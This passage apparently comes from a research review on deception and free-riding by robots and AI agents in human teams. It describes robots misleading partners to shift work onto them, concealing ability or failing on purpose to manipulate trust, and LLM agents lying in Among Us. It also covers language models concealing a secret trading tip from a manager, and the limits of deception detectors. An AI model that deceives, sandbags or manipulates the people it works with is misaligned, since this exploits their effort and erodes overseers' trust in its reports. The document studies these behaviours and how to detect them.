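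Suspicion helps a person who starts out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot. Losey and Sadigh also tested a starting belief that strongly favoured low weights. The trusting person's estimate was then 0.43, still high enough to make them carry. The rational person's estimate was 0.22, so the robot could not benefit from holding back.

| Model of the person | Starting belief | Robot fetches | Person fetches | Robot's score | Person's score |
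|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knows the weight | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable at will | Whatever suits the robot | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fully rational | All weights equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | All weights equally likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Fully rational | Low weights likely | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
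| Trusting | Low weights likely | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Rational opponents can also be manipulated in conflicts. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) computes the equilibrium between an attacker who must choose one of two assets and a defender who knows which choice would benefit the attacker. In one example, the defender's moves lead the attacker to assign probabilities of 53 and 47 per cent to the two possibilities, which gives both assets the same expected payoff. The defender gets no separate reward for deception, but keeps the attacker uncertain because this improves its own result.

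### Why pulling a table backwards can help both sides

Losey and Sadigh next simulated a person and a robot pushing a light table to a target for ten seconds. The robot's effort weight was around 5 and the person's was around 1. The simulated person initially estimated the robot's effort weight at between 0.05 and 0.15, and so expected far more help than the robot's reward justified.

The robot planning for an informed person and the robot planning for a person it could teach at will both pushed the table towards the target throughout. The robot planning for a trusting person first pulled the table away from the target. The person then raised their estimate of the weight this robot gave to effort, and took over the pushing. The robot's total cost, which combines its effort with the final error, was lower than that of the other two robots at every learning rate tested. The person's cost also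 fell.

The simulated person compares the robot's force with the force they expected and adjusts their estimate to reduce the difference. If the robot pushes weakly, the estimate stops rising once the person expects a push that weak. But if the robot pulls away from the target, the estimate keeps rising, because an honest robot would never pull away, whatever its weight, so the person never comes to expect it.

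Deception hurt the person in the plate task but helped in the table task because the tasks differed in who could do the work more easily. Carrying plates is slightly less burdensome for the robot than for the person, so the false belief shifts work to the wrong one and also loses a plate. With the table, effort is about five times as burdensome for the robot, and the person starts out badly wrong about this. The robot's pull moves the person's estimate in the right direction and shifts work to the person, who can do it more easily. Losey and Sadigh still call the pull misleading because it suggests that the robot has no interest in reaching the target.

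This robot used more total force than the other two, so it did not save effort either. It did better overall because the table finished closer to the target. The simulation also did not include a robot that could state its effort weight, which might have given both sides the benefit more directly.

The benefit also depends on the person learning from what they see. The researchers tried simulated people who never changed their estimate, and others who expected the robot to repeat its current action for the next few steps. When the person did not learn, pulling the table back only wasted effort, and the robot could do worse than either of the other two. It did less badly if it assumed that the person learned quickly, because it then pulled less. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot unsure of its partner start by assuming a fast learner.

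### Ten volunteers and a falling pole

To find out how real people respond, Losey and Sadigh asked ten volunteers aged 18 to 29 to use a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In the helpful version, it always pushed to bring the pole upright, while in the misleading version it first pushed the other way and unbalanced the pole.

The researchers wrote the misleading rule by hand. They also designed the robot to gain from the person's involvement as well as from the pole staying upright, which gave it a direct incentive to make people work. In the plate example, the robot's only such incentive was to save its own effort.

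Each volunteer completed five trials with each version, and half started with the misleading one. With the misleading version, people used the controls for significantly more of the time, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less of it.

Afterwards the volunteers answered questions on a seven-point scale. When asked whether the robot was trying to keep the pole upright, they gave the helpful version an average of 5.60 and the misleading one 3.45. They also reported adapting more to the misleading version (5.1 compared with 3.75). Yet they felt they understood the two versions about equally well, so they could not tell from their confidence that they were mistaken.

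The false belief is less clear-cut than these scores suggest. The rating combined two statements, one about keeping the pole upright and a reverse-scored one about the robot having a different objective from the person's. Anyone who agreed with the second statement was partly right, because the robot also gained from their involvement.

It is also unclear whether the belief caused the extra effort, because an unbalanced pole needs more correction whatever the person thinks of the robot. Adding a group who knew the robot's goal and faced the same pushes would have separated the two explanations. Losey and Sadigh think such robots could be useful in rehabilitation, though making a robot seem weaker to a patient than it is raises ethical questions.

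Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021) measured people's beliefs more directly in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*. Sixty people watched a simulated robot travel to one of two targets and moved a slider to show where they thought it was going. The robot might head for the wrong target and then turn, zigzag, or stay midway between the two targets until late. It might also go straight to its target, which could mislead anyone who had come to expect a trick. Each path became less effective with repetition, but over 20 rounds, a program that avoided recently used paths was better at keeping people guessing wrongly than one that chose at random.

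The robot's paths were scripted, not learned. Ayub and colleagues adapted the three deceptive ones from paths that Dragan and colleagues had developed for a robot arm. The viewers had no work to do, and the measure also counts uncertainty as deception, since a slider left in the middle scores half the maximum error. A physical robot can mislead people in a similar way. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested an arm with scripted movements that teasingly withheld a cone from 91 people, and reported both good and bad effects on their experience.

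### Hiding ability and failing on purpose

A robot can do better by hiding its ability even when it shares the person's reward completely. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) analysed tasks in which the person does not know whether the robot is capable or limited. In one, a near block is worth 1 point and a far block 2, but the pair can reach the far block only if the robot is capable. Suppose the person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable and cannot find out in time. Trying for the far block is then worth 0.4 points on average, while the near block is worth a guaranteed 1 point.

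A capable robot therefore does best to head for the near block as well, and the person becomes wrongly certain that it is limited. This false belief is a by-product that doesn't benefit the robot, since the pair would have scored 2 if the person had known the truth. The robot has therefore not deceived the person in the sense used here. In simulations, such concealment was more often the best plan when the task was short or the person learned slowly.

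Sagheb and colleagues compared a robot that concealed its ability with one that earned a bonus for revealing it. Thirty people shared control of a simulated car online, and 13 built towers of blocks with a real robot arm. In both experiments people scored higher with the concealing robot and showed no clear preference between the two. The tower builders were right about whether the arm was capable 48 per cent of the time when it concealed its ability and 75 per cent of the time when it revealed it.

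However, the scoring of the towers favoured a predictable partner. A pair gained 0.5 points when both chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they differed, while a taller block added only 0.1. The concealing robot chose the same block whatever its ability, so its partner could easily match it.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a case in which a robot should fail on purpose. A robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if it breaks the glass and gets nothing if the person steps in. If the robot would break the glass nine times in ten, letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, but someone who trusts the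 robot too much will let it try anyway.

The researchers used reports from 222 people to model how trust changes after successes and failures, then computed the robot's best plan. The robot first reaches for the can. If the person does not step in, the robot infers that their trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. The researchers had reduced the reward for each bottle to 0.3, so the robot lost little reward by failing deliberately.

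As with the table, the pretence corrects a larger mistake than it causes. The person underrates the robot's skill with bottles but becomes rightly wary of letting it handle the glass. No one has shown that real people would respond this way, because the robot always succeeded in the experiments, which involved 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory.

Whether a plan of this kind is harmless depends on the robot's model of the person. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulates a robot whose model predicts that people who distrust it will do the opposite of what it recommends. The robot deliberately lowers their trust to exploit that reaction. The paper proposes rewarding the robot for gaining trust, which removes the incentive to lower it.

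### Agents that pretend to work

A robot that can also talk has a second way to mislead. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game *Among Us* in the three-dimensional world of *Minecraft*. Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, controlled all eight players. Six crewmates do chores around the map while two imposters try to kill them without being seen. When a player reports a body or presses an emergency button, everyone meets to talk and vote on whom to eject. Players can talk only in these meetings, so an imposter deceives by movement between meetings and by words during them. For example, it might flee from a body and then invent an alibi when the players meet.

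The researchers identified 23 kinds of deceptive act and used a language model to label them. The most common in the first 192 matches was pretending to do a chore, with 2,194 instances. This resembles a worker trying to look busy, but imposters have no real chores, so their pretending leaves no extra work for anyone else.

Imposters won more often in matches where they more frequently killed out of sight (a correlation of 0.43) or fled after killing (0.41). Accusing someone else was less strongly correlated with winning (0.16), and inventing an alibi had almost no correlation. Ahn and colleagues conclude that movement contributed more than words. They may be right, but imposters also win by killing crewmates, so these correlations partly reflect the number of kills rather than how well the imposters hid them.

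The value of looking busy is even less certain. Across the 192 matches, pretending to do chores barely correlated with winning (−0.07). In a second experiment comparing models, the three best imposters pretended an average of 12.6 times a match and the three worst 1.9 times. This comparison covers only six models, so the difference could come from something else that distinguishes them.

The rules of the game gave the imposters a reason to deceive, and the researchers trained no model to do so. Some imposters received worked examples of deceptive tactics, while others received only the rules and their role. Those without examples stalked victims, killed out of sight and fled more often, so the models did not need examples to behave this way. When GPT-4.1-mini controlled every player, changing only the software for the crewmates' memory and planning cut the imposters' win rate from 60 to 25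 per cent.

These agents also had a text description of the whole map and every player's last known position, which a household robot would lack. When imposters had only their own first-person view, they made no kills in ten matches. No people took part, so the experiment cannot show whether the movements would have fooled a person.

### What robots have learned from people

None of the robots above learned from people to feign weakness so that a person would take over the robot's work. A few systems have learned to influence people in other ways.

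Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a version of Overcooked using recordings of people playing together, then tested it with ten people. In one task, a soup earned double if the person delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the person. In one example, the person then dropped an onion and went to plate the soup. No one in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down by mistake and others may have picked up a plate that happened to be close. The training combined these two behaviors.

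In another task, soups made only from tomatoes earned double. A version of the agent that estimated its partner's current strategy learned to block the way to the onions until the person switched to tomatoes. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, it did no better than agents trained by other methods, so its advantage with people came from changing their behaviour. The agent had therefore learned to shift work onto a person when that earned more reward. But putting a plate within reach and blocking a path do not misrepresent anything, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether either gave anyone a false belief.

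Physical robots have learned while interacting with people. In *RILI* (2022), a robot that had practised with simulated partners pushed blocks across a table to people, who built towers from them. Only the robot had the desired design. Over 35 rounds, it learned to influence which tower people built. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes a similar tower task with 30 rounds, and a game in which a virtual robot learned to anticipate where people would hide. The robots kept information from the tower builders, but assembling the blocks was already the builders' job, so the robots had no work of their own to pass on.

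The machine built by Chasnov and colleagues came closer to exploitation. It learned from real people how to steer a game to its own advantage. Unlike the plate-carrying robot, it did not model people's beliefs or estimate their costs, and needed only their actions and its own cost. A robot whose cost included its own effort could learn by the same rule, and might discover that a weak or hesitant push makes people work harder, though none of these studies tested this.

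## Telling free-riding from a fair division of labour, and deception from error

A robot that pushes weakly may be leaving work to its partner, or it may have a weak motor. If the partner underestimates the robot's strength, the robot may have misled them, or they may have misread an honest signal. The shared score is seldom enough to distinguish these cases, so anyone judging a trained agent needs comparisons that can tell them apart.

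### Comparing effort with ability

Suppose a person and a robot have ten boxes to move, and the person carries eight of them. Suppose also that the effort of carrying n boxes is kn², so each extra box is harder than the last, and that k is lower for a stronger carrier. The table compares a weak robot, whose k is 4, with a robot as strong as the person, both of whom have a k of 1.

| | Person's cost for 8 boxes | Robot's cost for 2 boxes | Total | Total if each carries 5 |
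|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robot | 64 | 16 | 80 | 125 |
| Equally able robot | 64 | 4 | 68 | 50 |

With the weak robot, this split takes the least total effort, and moving one box either way raises the total to 85. Compared with equal shares, it adds 39 to the person's effort but takes 84 off the robot's. With the equally able robot, the same split still adds 39 to the person's effort but takes only 21 off the robot's. It is then free-riding, because it shifts work onto the person and raises the total. Qu and colleagues measure the gap between the two players' efforts, which is 48 with the weak robot and 60 with the able one, so their measure alone would flag both cases. The efficient split with the weak robot may still be unfair, since the person bears four fifths of the total effort.

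To run this test, a judge records how much effort each side puts into the joint task and then has each side do the task alone. In the example, moving all ten boxes would take the person 100 units of effort and the weak robot 400, which gives the two values of k. The judge then changes which side is better placed to do the work and checks whether the split changes too.

An agent has little reason to hold back in a solo trial, because nobody else will make up for it. The plate-carrying robot would fetch two plates a round alone but fetched only one with a trusting partner. However, an agent would have a reason to underperform in the trial if the result determined its later share of the work.

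Whether a division of labour counts as fair can depend on how the work is measured. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), for example, distinguishes giving a person an equal share of the subtasks from giving them an equal share of the effort.

People working together don't always insist on equal shares. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) had pairs move a ball across a touchscreen. One person dragged it to one of two gaps in a wall, and the other moved it the rest of the way. The first person tended to choose the gap that made the whole path shorter, even when this lengthened their own part. *Computing Joint Action Costs* cites further evidence that pairs try to keep their total effort low rather than contribute equally on every trial.

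However, the shorter path in that task was also the quicker one. Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by offering pairs a choice between a goal that required both people to drag an object and a goal that required only one person to do so. In one condition, the joint goal was closer but needed a third more dragging in total. People chose it more often than when the two goals were equally far away, so they seem to have been saving time rather than effort. A robot that divided work this way would look wasteful to a judge who measured only distance or force.

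### A maze in which either partner may be better placed

Some studies report only how often an agent involves a person. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, argue that this rate cannot show whether the agent divides work well. An agent may hand work over often because the person is better placed to do it or because the agent is unable to, and it may do so rarely because it is competent or because it has failed to notice that the person could do better.

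The experiment puts a language model and a person in the same maze, each with an avatar. The task ends when either avatar reaches the target, and the aim is to use as few turns as possible. Only one avatar moves each turn. The model can move its own or hand the turn to the person, with or without a suggested direction. The model has access to the whole maze layout and both positions, while the person sees only the area around their own avatar.

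Li and colleagues first had each of four models solve 50 mazes alone. The shortest route took five moves, and the limit was ten. For the joint games, they varied the starting positions so that the model's route was two moves shorter, the routes were equal, or the person's route was two moves shorter. The prompt never included these distances. Four people played 120 games each, which gave 40 games for every combination of model and starting position. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model gave the first move to the person. The last column averages the three conditions.

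| Model | Mazes solved alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Command A+ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 28.3 |
| Command R | 22 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The average rate at which a model gave away the first move doesn't show whether its choices depended on the routes. GPT-5.6 Sol gave away the first move in 27.5 per cent of games, and only when the person had the shorter route, but a model that did so at random in 27.5 per cent of games would have the same average. Command R's higher average is more likely to reflect poor navigation than generosity or laziness, because it solved few mazes alone and its choices didn't depend on who had the shorter route.

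The team's score can also be misleading. Command R's team finished 17.5 per cent of games when the model started closer and 45 per cent when the person started closer, but the model involved the person about equally often over the whole game in both conditions. The person's better starting position probably explains the improvement.

These results come from language models working with real people, but the four people co-wrote the paper and there were only ten mazes. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.5 per cent is also wide, running from 60 to 100. More importantly, the maze separates good allocation from weak ability but gives a model no incentive to free-ride, because the score counted every turn equally, whoever moved. A researcher could add an incentive by penalising the model for its own moves. If the model then handed over moves even when its own route was shorter, ability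 would no longer explain the split.

### Three checks for deception

A judge can compare an agent's signal with the information the agent had, check whether the signal changes when the agent cannot influence its partner, and check whether the partner's false belief raises the agent's reward.

A war game from Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, is simple enough that we can do all of this by hand. A defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its ground or retreats. An opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gains 2 if the opponent does not attack, and 1 for holding when strong or retreating when weak.

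At equilibrium, the opponent attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender gets 1 by retreating and 2 by holding, so it bluffs. The opponent still does best not to attack a defender that holds, because nine in ten of them are strong.

The bluff meets all three conditions. The defender knows that it is weak but acts as a strong one would. If the opponent could never attack, a weak defender would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by holding, so it would stop bluffing. If the opponent knew the defender was weak, it would attack, and holding would earn the defender 0 instead of 2.

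#### What the agent knew

A robot that plans with an explicit weight on its own effort is easy to check, because the judge can read the number. With a language model, the judge has to ask, and a later answer is poor evidence of what the model had in mind earlier. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only that they had done so. When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten, because they had not chosen until they were asked. When the prompt contained a secret choice from the start, the models recovered it in all 160 cases.

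The customer-service tests described earlier avoid this problem by asking a neutral question before the conversation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also includes 48 cases, out of 112, in which the company is right to refuse, so that a justified refusal does not count as a lie. But the neutral question covers only the customer's entitlement, and an agent may also invent a fee or a deadline. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a model that answers correctly under a neutral prompt may sincerely give a different answer under another.

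#### Whether influence matters

Shkolnikov also had the models play the part of a trading program that had acted on a secret tip and then had to answer a manager's question about it. The manager either already knew about the tip or knew only what the program reported. Concealing the tip made no difference to the payoff, but the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 in the other when the manager did not know. The gap depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 and 25 points, respectively, when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

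A signal may also persist as a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it has probably learned that whining gets the door opened and isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Smith and colleagues want to detect only deception that involves such reasoning. Under the definition used here, the habit also counts as deception if it persists because owners believe the whine.

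To detect habits, the judge has to repeat the training with a partner that the agent cannot influence. When Sahbane and colleagues did this in the war game, the weak defender learned to retreat. A signal that disappears under this test must have depended on the partner, but it may still have been honest. In their other game, an agent earns reward only by helping or misleading a partner who is betting on a number, and it learned nothing when it could not influence that partner.

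#### Whether the false belief pays

Here the judge tells the partner the truth, keeps the agent's behaviour the same and compares the agent's rewards with those it got while the partner was deceived. The plate-carrying robot meets this condition, since holding back earned it more reward only while the person was deceived. The comparison is harder with language models, because their reward in a story exists only in the prompt. Shkolnikov varied whether concealment preserved the trading profit, but checks of whether the models had registered the profit failed in the experimental conditions that mattered, so the experiment doesn't show whether the profit caused the concealment.

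### A mistake, a bluff and an ambiguous signal

Suppose a robot is helping a person carry a crate. It flashes a low-battery light, and the person takes more of the weight. The battery gauge may be faulty, or the robot may flash the light when its battery is full because people then lift more. Another robot has no light but pauses before each lift, and people interpret the pause as a sign of weakness.

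| Behaviour | Contradicts what the robot knew? | Disappears after training with a partner it cannot influence? | False belief raises its reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from a faulty gauge | No | No | Perhaps, by luck |
| Light when the gauge reads full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause from a slow motor | No clear claim to check | No | Perhaps, by luck |
| Pause that training kept because people lift more | No clear claim to check | Yes | Yes |

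A higher reward does not prove that an agent deceived its partner, because a faulty gauge can also make the partner work harder. A true statement can still be deceptive. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. Anyone judging a pause or a selective report therefore has to rely mainly on what the partner believes and on what happens when training removes the agent's influence.

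Language models can also err by chance, because they usually pick their words partly at random. In Shkolnikov's tests, about one sampled answer in five was false when the sampling settings allowed a false answer, even though the models generally ranked the true answer higher. A judge should therefore repeat a trial before treating one false answer as a strategy.

### Where the measurements fail

These checks take many trials, so researchers often replace the human partner with a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom objected when the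 agent made an error, which inflated the agent's success rate. Such a simulator may also do an idle agent's work without complaint, so a test could miss the point at which a person would stop helping.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested four methods for checking simulators. None detected a simulator that gave one agent more favourable feedback, although the bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

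Researchers also use language models to judge whether an agent lied. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), such a judge caught 88.9 per cent of the responses that people called deceptive and wrongly flagged 11.4 per cent of the rest. When deception is rare, these error rates would make most flags wrong. If only 5 responses in 100 were deceptive, the judge would flag about 15, of which only 4 or 5 would be deceptive. The paper also warns that agreement between judges does not measure accuracy, because nobody has a true label for these responses. People disagree as well. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts who labelled the same responses for deception agreed on 96.7 per cent of those about economics but only 78.3 per cent of those about education.

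Belief misalignment, which compares a listener's belief with the truth, has a similar weakness. Abdulhai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.788 between this measure and human ratings, but a language model estimated the listener's beliefs, and the raters were reading conversations between language models. The correlation shows that the measure tracks what looks deceptive to an observer, which may differ from what would have fooled a participant.

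Questionnaires have the opposite problem, because they collect participants' own views but often record only an impression. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) measured how fast people decorated virtual cookies, then had an algorithm balance the work by ability and preference. Their simulation predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but the six participants gave it an average of 3.33. Some had also considered task difficulty, and the most capable wanted more of the work they did best. The figure is rough with so few people, but it shows that a low rating need not mean that a partner shirked. The questionnaire in the pole-balancing experiment likewise recorded an impression of the robot's aims, which is weak evidence of a specific false belief.

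Sahbane and colleagues instead infer belief from action. They define an agent as believing something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. A judge can apply this definition to people by telling half of them the robot's true strength and checking whether that half pushes less hard than the rest.

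## How people respond to selfish, fair and generous machine partners

Few of the agents that learned to mislead or free-ride have interacted with people. The stubborn bargaining agents of Lewis and colleagues did, and many people walked away from them. Experiments can show how people respond to such partners, but the results depend on choices the experimenter makes beforehand.

### What a test with people has to settle

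People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Psychologists call this difference the machine penalty, and the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. It complicates any test of an agent's strategy, because people may be reacting to what the agent does or simply to the fact that it is a program. To separate the two, an experimenter can keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what people are told about it, or have a human assistant secretly carry out the program's moves.

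Payment matters too, since people can easily be generous with worthless points. Most of the experiments below paid people according to their scores, though the sums were small. But a program has no use for its winnings, so someone who takes its share may feel that nobody has lost anything.

The experimenter must also decide whether the partners meet again and whether people can leave, since repeated meetings and the option to leave can each limit how far one player exploits the other. Finally, the agent may have learned its strategy or follow a script. Of the experiments below, only those with the Block Dilemma and Coins used agents that learned from reward.

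### A robot that would not adjust

Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, had 96 people play an investment game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. In each round the person and the robot each had 10 units of play money and chose how much to invest with a second robot, the banker. NAO's first choice was usually 3 or 4 units away from the person's. NAO then revised its choice, and the person saw the revision before making their own. The banker received triple the combined investment and returned part of it, minus a penalty equal to the gap between the two final choices. Both players could avoid a loss by bringing their choices closer together.

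NAO followed a script, either as a collaborative robot that moved close to the person's first choice or as a fixed robot that stayed near its own. Everyone played 20 rounds with each. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if the person moved towards the robot's final choice, or stayed put when the robot had already matched them. By this measure, people cooperated in 48 per cent of rounds with the collaborative robot and 44 per cent with the fixed one. Zanatto and colleagues conclude that people rewarded the robot's cooperation and punished its selfishness by responding in kind.

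The difference was statistically significant but small. The measure favoured the collaborative robot because only that robot could match a person's first choice. The "selfish" robot was stubborn but not idle, since it invested its own money. The full stake in each round was worth only about 3 pence.

The robot's manner sometimes made a larger difference. When the banker returned little, people cooperated in 51 per cent of rounds with a robot that talked, pointed and looked at them, compared with 38 per cent for a silent, motionless one. When the banker was generous, they cooperated less with the talking robot (43 per cent) than with the silent one (52 per cent). Talking also raised people's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness, while its strategy had no significant effect on those ratings. Trust questionnaires may therefore reflect a robot's manner more than its conduct.

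### Taking turns with a learning robot

In the Block Dilemma, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A player whose blocks all share a colour or a shape, or have nothing in common, earns the blocks' total value in cents. Anyone else loses a quarter of that value. The best set is the squares, and both players do well on average if one takes the squares, the other takes the triangles, and they swap every round. Safer sets pay both players less, but swapping is risky because a player who gives up the squares in one round relies on the other to do the same in the next.

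Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, gave this game to a robot arm with a screen for a face. The robot used S#, a learning algorithm that chooses among strategies it has computed from the rules and from earlier play. These include taking turns, always demanding the squares and always giving them up. In round t, S# considers only the strategies in the set

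E(t) = {e_j : ρ_j(t) ≥ α(t)}

where ρ_j(t) is what strategy e_j could earn if the partner went along with it, and α(t) is the robot's aspiration level, the average payoff it currently expects from success. The aspiration starts high and moves towards what the robot actually earns. S# therefore spends the early rounds mostly on bullying or turn-taking, and considers the safer sets only after those have failed.

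The researchers first watched 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds. The ten pairs who could talk often took turns with the squares, and each player earned $1.08 a round on average. The ten silent pairs never managed to take turns, mostly settled for the safer sets, and earned $0.67. In one of the talking pairs, a player kept taking the squares until the other threatened to retaliate and then did so, spoiling a round for both. They alternated from then on.

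Another 45 people played with the robot, and all could speak to it in set phrases. When the robot gave no signals of its own, the pair cooperated in about a quarter of rounds. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, and also when it showed only emotion and awareness of its surroundings. When the robot stated its plans, people earned $0.76 a round and the robot earned $1.04, compared with $0.46 and $0.76 when it did not.

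The robot was still unfair when it could state its plans. It proposed keeping the squares for itself in 12 of those 22 games, while people made that demand in only four. Over all the games, the robot earned $0.90 a round and people earned $0.61.

To test whether people were reacting to the machine or to its strategy, Whiting and colleagues had ten more people play in silence against a human assistant who secretly followed S#. The results closely resembled those with the silent robot, and these people earned only about half as much as people with an ordinary human partner. This small comparison suggests that the strategy caused most of the loss in earnings. S# pursued a profitable arrangement that people playing in silence considered too risky to try.

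### Choosing a partner in Coins

Coins gives players a clearer way to be selfish. Two players of different colours move around a room collecting coins, and each coin earns its collector 1 point. Taking a coin of the other player's colour also costs that player 2 points. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents for this game in self-play and then tested them with 501 people in three studies. Each agent learned to increase

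U = r_self cos θ + r_other sin θ

where r_self and r_other are the two players' points and θ sets how much the agent values the other's. At θ = 0° the agent values only its own points, so every coin is worth 1 to it, and it learned to take them all. At 45° it values both players' points equally. Taking the other player's coin is then worth about −0.71, and these prosocial agents learned to leave such coins alone. McKee and colleagues also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones.

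In the first study, 101 people played twelve one-minute rounds, rated each agent's warmth and competence, and said which agents they preferred. They liked the prosocial agents best. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, probably because it took fewer of their coins. People strongly preferred agents they rated as warmer and slightly preferred those they rated as less competent. The two ratings together predicted preferences better than people's own scores did. A second study, with 99 people and payoffs changed so that nobody could lose points, had similar results.

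In the third study, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People who had rated the agent as warm were more likely to stay with it, while its perceived competence made no significant difference. Impressions again predicted the choice better than scores did.

Of the studies described here, this one most directly tests how people treat an agent that has learned to be selfish. But moving around the room carries no penalty, so the selfish agent was greedy rather than lazy. People who reject a partner for stealing coins might still tolerate one that leaves them most of the work.

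### When people take advantage of the machine

Some players in Coins admitted to taking coins from the gentle agents and said they felt bad about it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) examined how people take advantage of AI partners in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. All the games were one-off encounters without conversation, and the AI partners made choices modelled on those of earlier human players.

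In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who either splits the points at 70 each or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. In Chicken, each player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but if both defect, both get nothing. The table shows percentages for the first four experiments.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
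|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79 | 83 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
| Chicken | 67 | 70 | 69 | 56 |
| Stag Hunt | 78 | 79 | 86 | 80 |

People expected the machine to be about as cooperative as a person, so distrust cannot explain why they cooperated less with it. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns 100 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting, so the only reason to defect would be to finish ahead of the partner. People's rates of cooperation with humans and machines did not differ significantly in this game, which makes rivalry an unlikely motive too. People took advantage of the machine when they could profit from it.

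In the last experiment, the partner first took a risk that could not raise its own payoff. Among the people who then decided how to respond, 43 per cent returned the kindness when the partner was human and 22 per cent did when it was an AI, with about 50 decisions in each group. Those who exploited the AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a person. In the Trust game, people still exploited the AI when its winnings went to an institution, so the belief that nobody loses explains at most part of the behaviour.

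These results are compatible with the guilt that players expressed in McKee and colleagues' Coins study, although McKee and colleagues see a conflict. People may feel some guilt about cheating a machine but less than they would about cheating a person, and the Coins players had no human partner for comparison.

### Why unconditional generosity is a poor cure

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. The two players exchanged messages before each choice. Some students played other students, and the rest played GPT-4 with one of three personas, set by a prompt rather than by training. The selfish persona maximized its own payoff, the cooperative one maximized the joint payoff, and the fair one weighed both while slightly favouring itself.

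When students knew what their partner was, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other students cooperated with each other. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, and about one standard deviation less with the selfish ones. The key results were the same when students knew only that their partner might be a machine. Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, but still defected against them.

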